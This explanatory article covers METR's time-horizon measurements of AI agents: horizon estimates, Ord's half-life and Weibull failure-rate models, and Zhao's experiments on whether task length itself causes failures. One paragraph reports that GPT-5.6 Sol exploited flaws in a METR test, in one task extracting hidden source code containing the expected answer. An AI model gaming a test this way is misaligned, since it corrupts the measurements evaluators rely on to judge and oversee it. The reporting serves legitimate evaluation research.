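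Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5's success depended mostly on which task it was given. The model, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but they agreed on about two thirds.

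### How long is the horizon now?

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were guesses. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

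Cheating also complicated METR's (2026) June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Such a shortcut can turn a task of many hours into a short one.

Extrapolating from shorter tasks can evidently also be too pessimistic. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had calculated from the long-run trend that the horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

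The update also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. When METR (2026) enlarged an earlier version of the suite in January, it acknowledged that changing the mix of tasks slightly changes what the horizon measures.

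### Do AI agents have a half-life?

If long tasks fail only because they offer more chances to go wrong, success should fall with length in a predictable way. The philosopher Toby Ord tested this idea on METR's early data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failure is the same in every minute of human working time that the agent gets through. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

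S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula pᵗ with t measured in minutes instead of steps. The 50% horizon, h, works like a half-life, since each additional h minutes of task length halves the chance of success. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon.

The model fitted the data reasonably well, but later fits let the hazard rate change as a task goes on. They used the Weibull curve,

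S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ),

where κ = 1 gives a constant rate and a lower κ makes the rate appear to decline. Zhao reports estimates between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the rate probably isn't constant. The table shows the difference for κ = 0.7.

| Length of task | Success at a constant rate | Success with κ = 0.7 |
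|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 87% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 65% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 32% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 16% |

With a declining rate, an agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than Ord's first model predicts. The choice between a constant and a declining rate matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the constant rate puts the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes, while κ = 0.7 puts it at about six minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

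### Two short tasks or one long one

A mix of easy and hard tasks can look like a declining risk of failure, so Zhao used METR's repeated runs to compare doing a task twice with doing one twice as long.

For leading models on METR's larger suite, a two-hour task is evidently harder than a one-hour task done twice. Zhao's median estimate is that two successes at a task are about as likely as one success at a task 1.4 times as long. If the risk of failure per minute were constant within each task and the same for short and long tasks, two successes at a one-hour task would be as likely as one success at a two-hour task, because both require surviving two hours of risk.

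One reason could be that failures become more frequent later in a task, for example because errors build up. Another is that tasks that take people longer are harder from the start. Zhao proves that success rates on finished tasks generally can't separate these explanations, however many runs they include. The estimate is also uncertain. When Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had actually timed people, the results didn't rule out a constant failure rate for any of the ten leading models.

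METR's data support the claim that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but not the claim that length causes those failures. Ord's constant failure rate is a useful rough description of how success falls as tasks get longer. It is weak evidence that agents fail through small independent slips, because the failure rate may differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

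Zhao's chains of small calculations help isolate the effect of length because the same steps appear in a short task and a long one. Among Qwen3-8B runs that were still correct after 18 steps, 1.8% went wrong in the next six when the chain ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs that got the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

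Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task that started from the correct 24th value. The failure rate in each group of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in a short chain. Someone who tested the second half separately would badly overestimate how often the model completes the whole task, because a short test with short lists of numbers leaves out most of what makes the long task harder.

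Benchmark designers can look for this effect without pairing every task. They need tasks of different lengths with comparable openings, and a record of whether each run is still correct at a fixed point. Zhao tried this by randomly splitting the 100 chains of one experiment, with half at each length. The difference was statistically significant in all 200 splits, and in 76% of the splits for another experiment. For a realistic task such as repairing software, the hard part would be writing short and long versions that begin with the same work.
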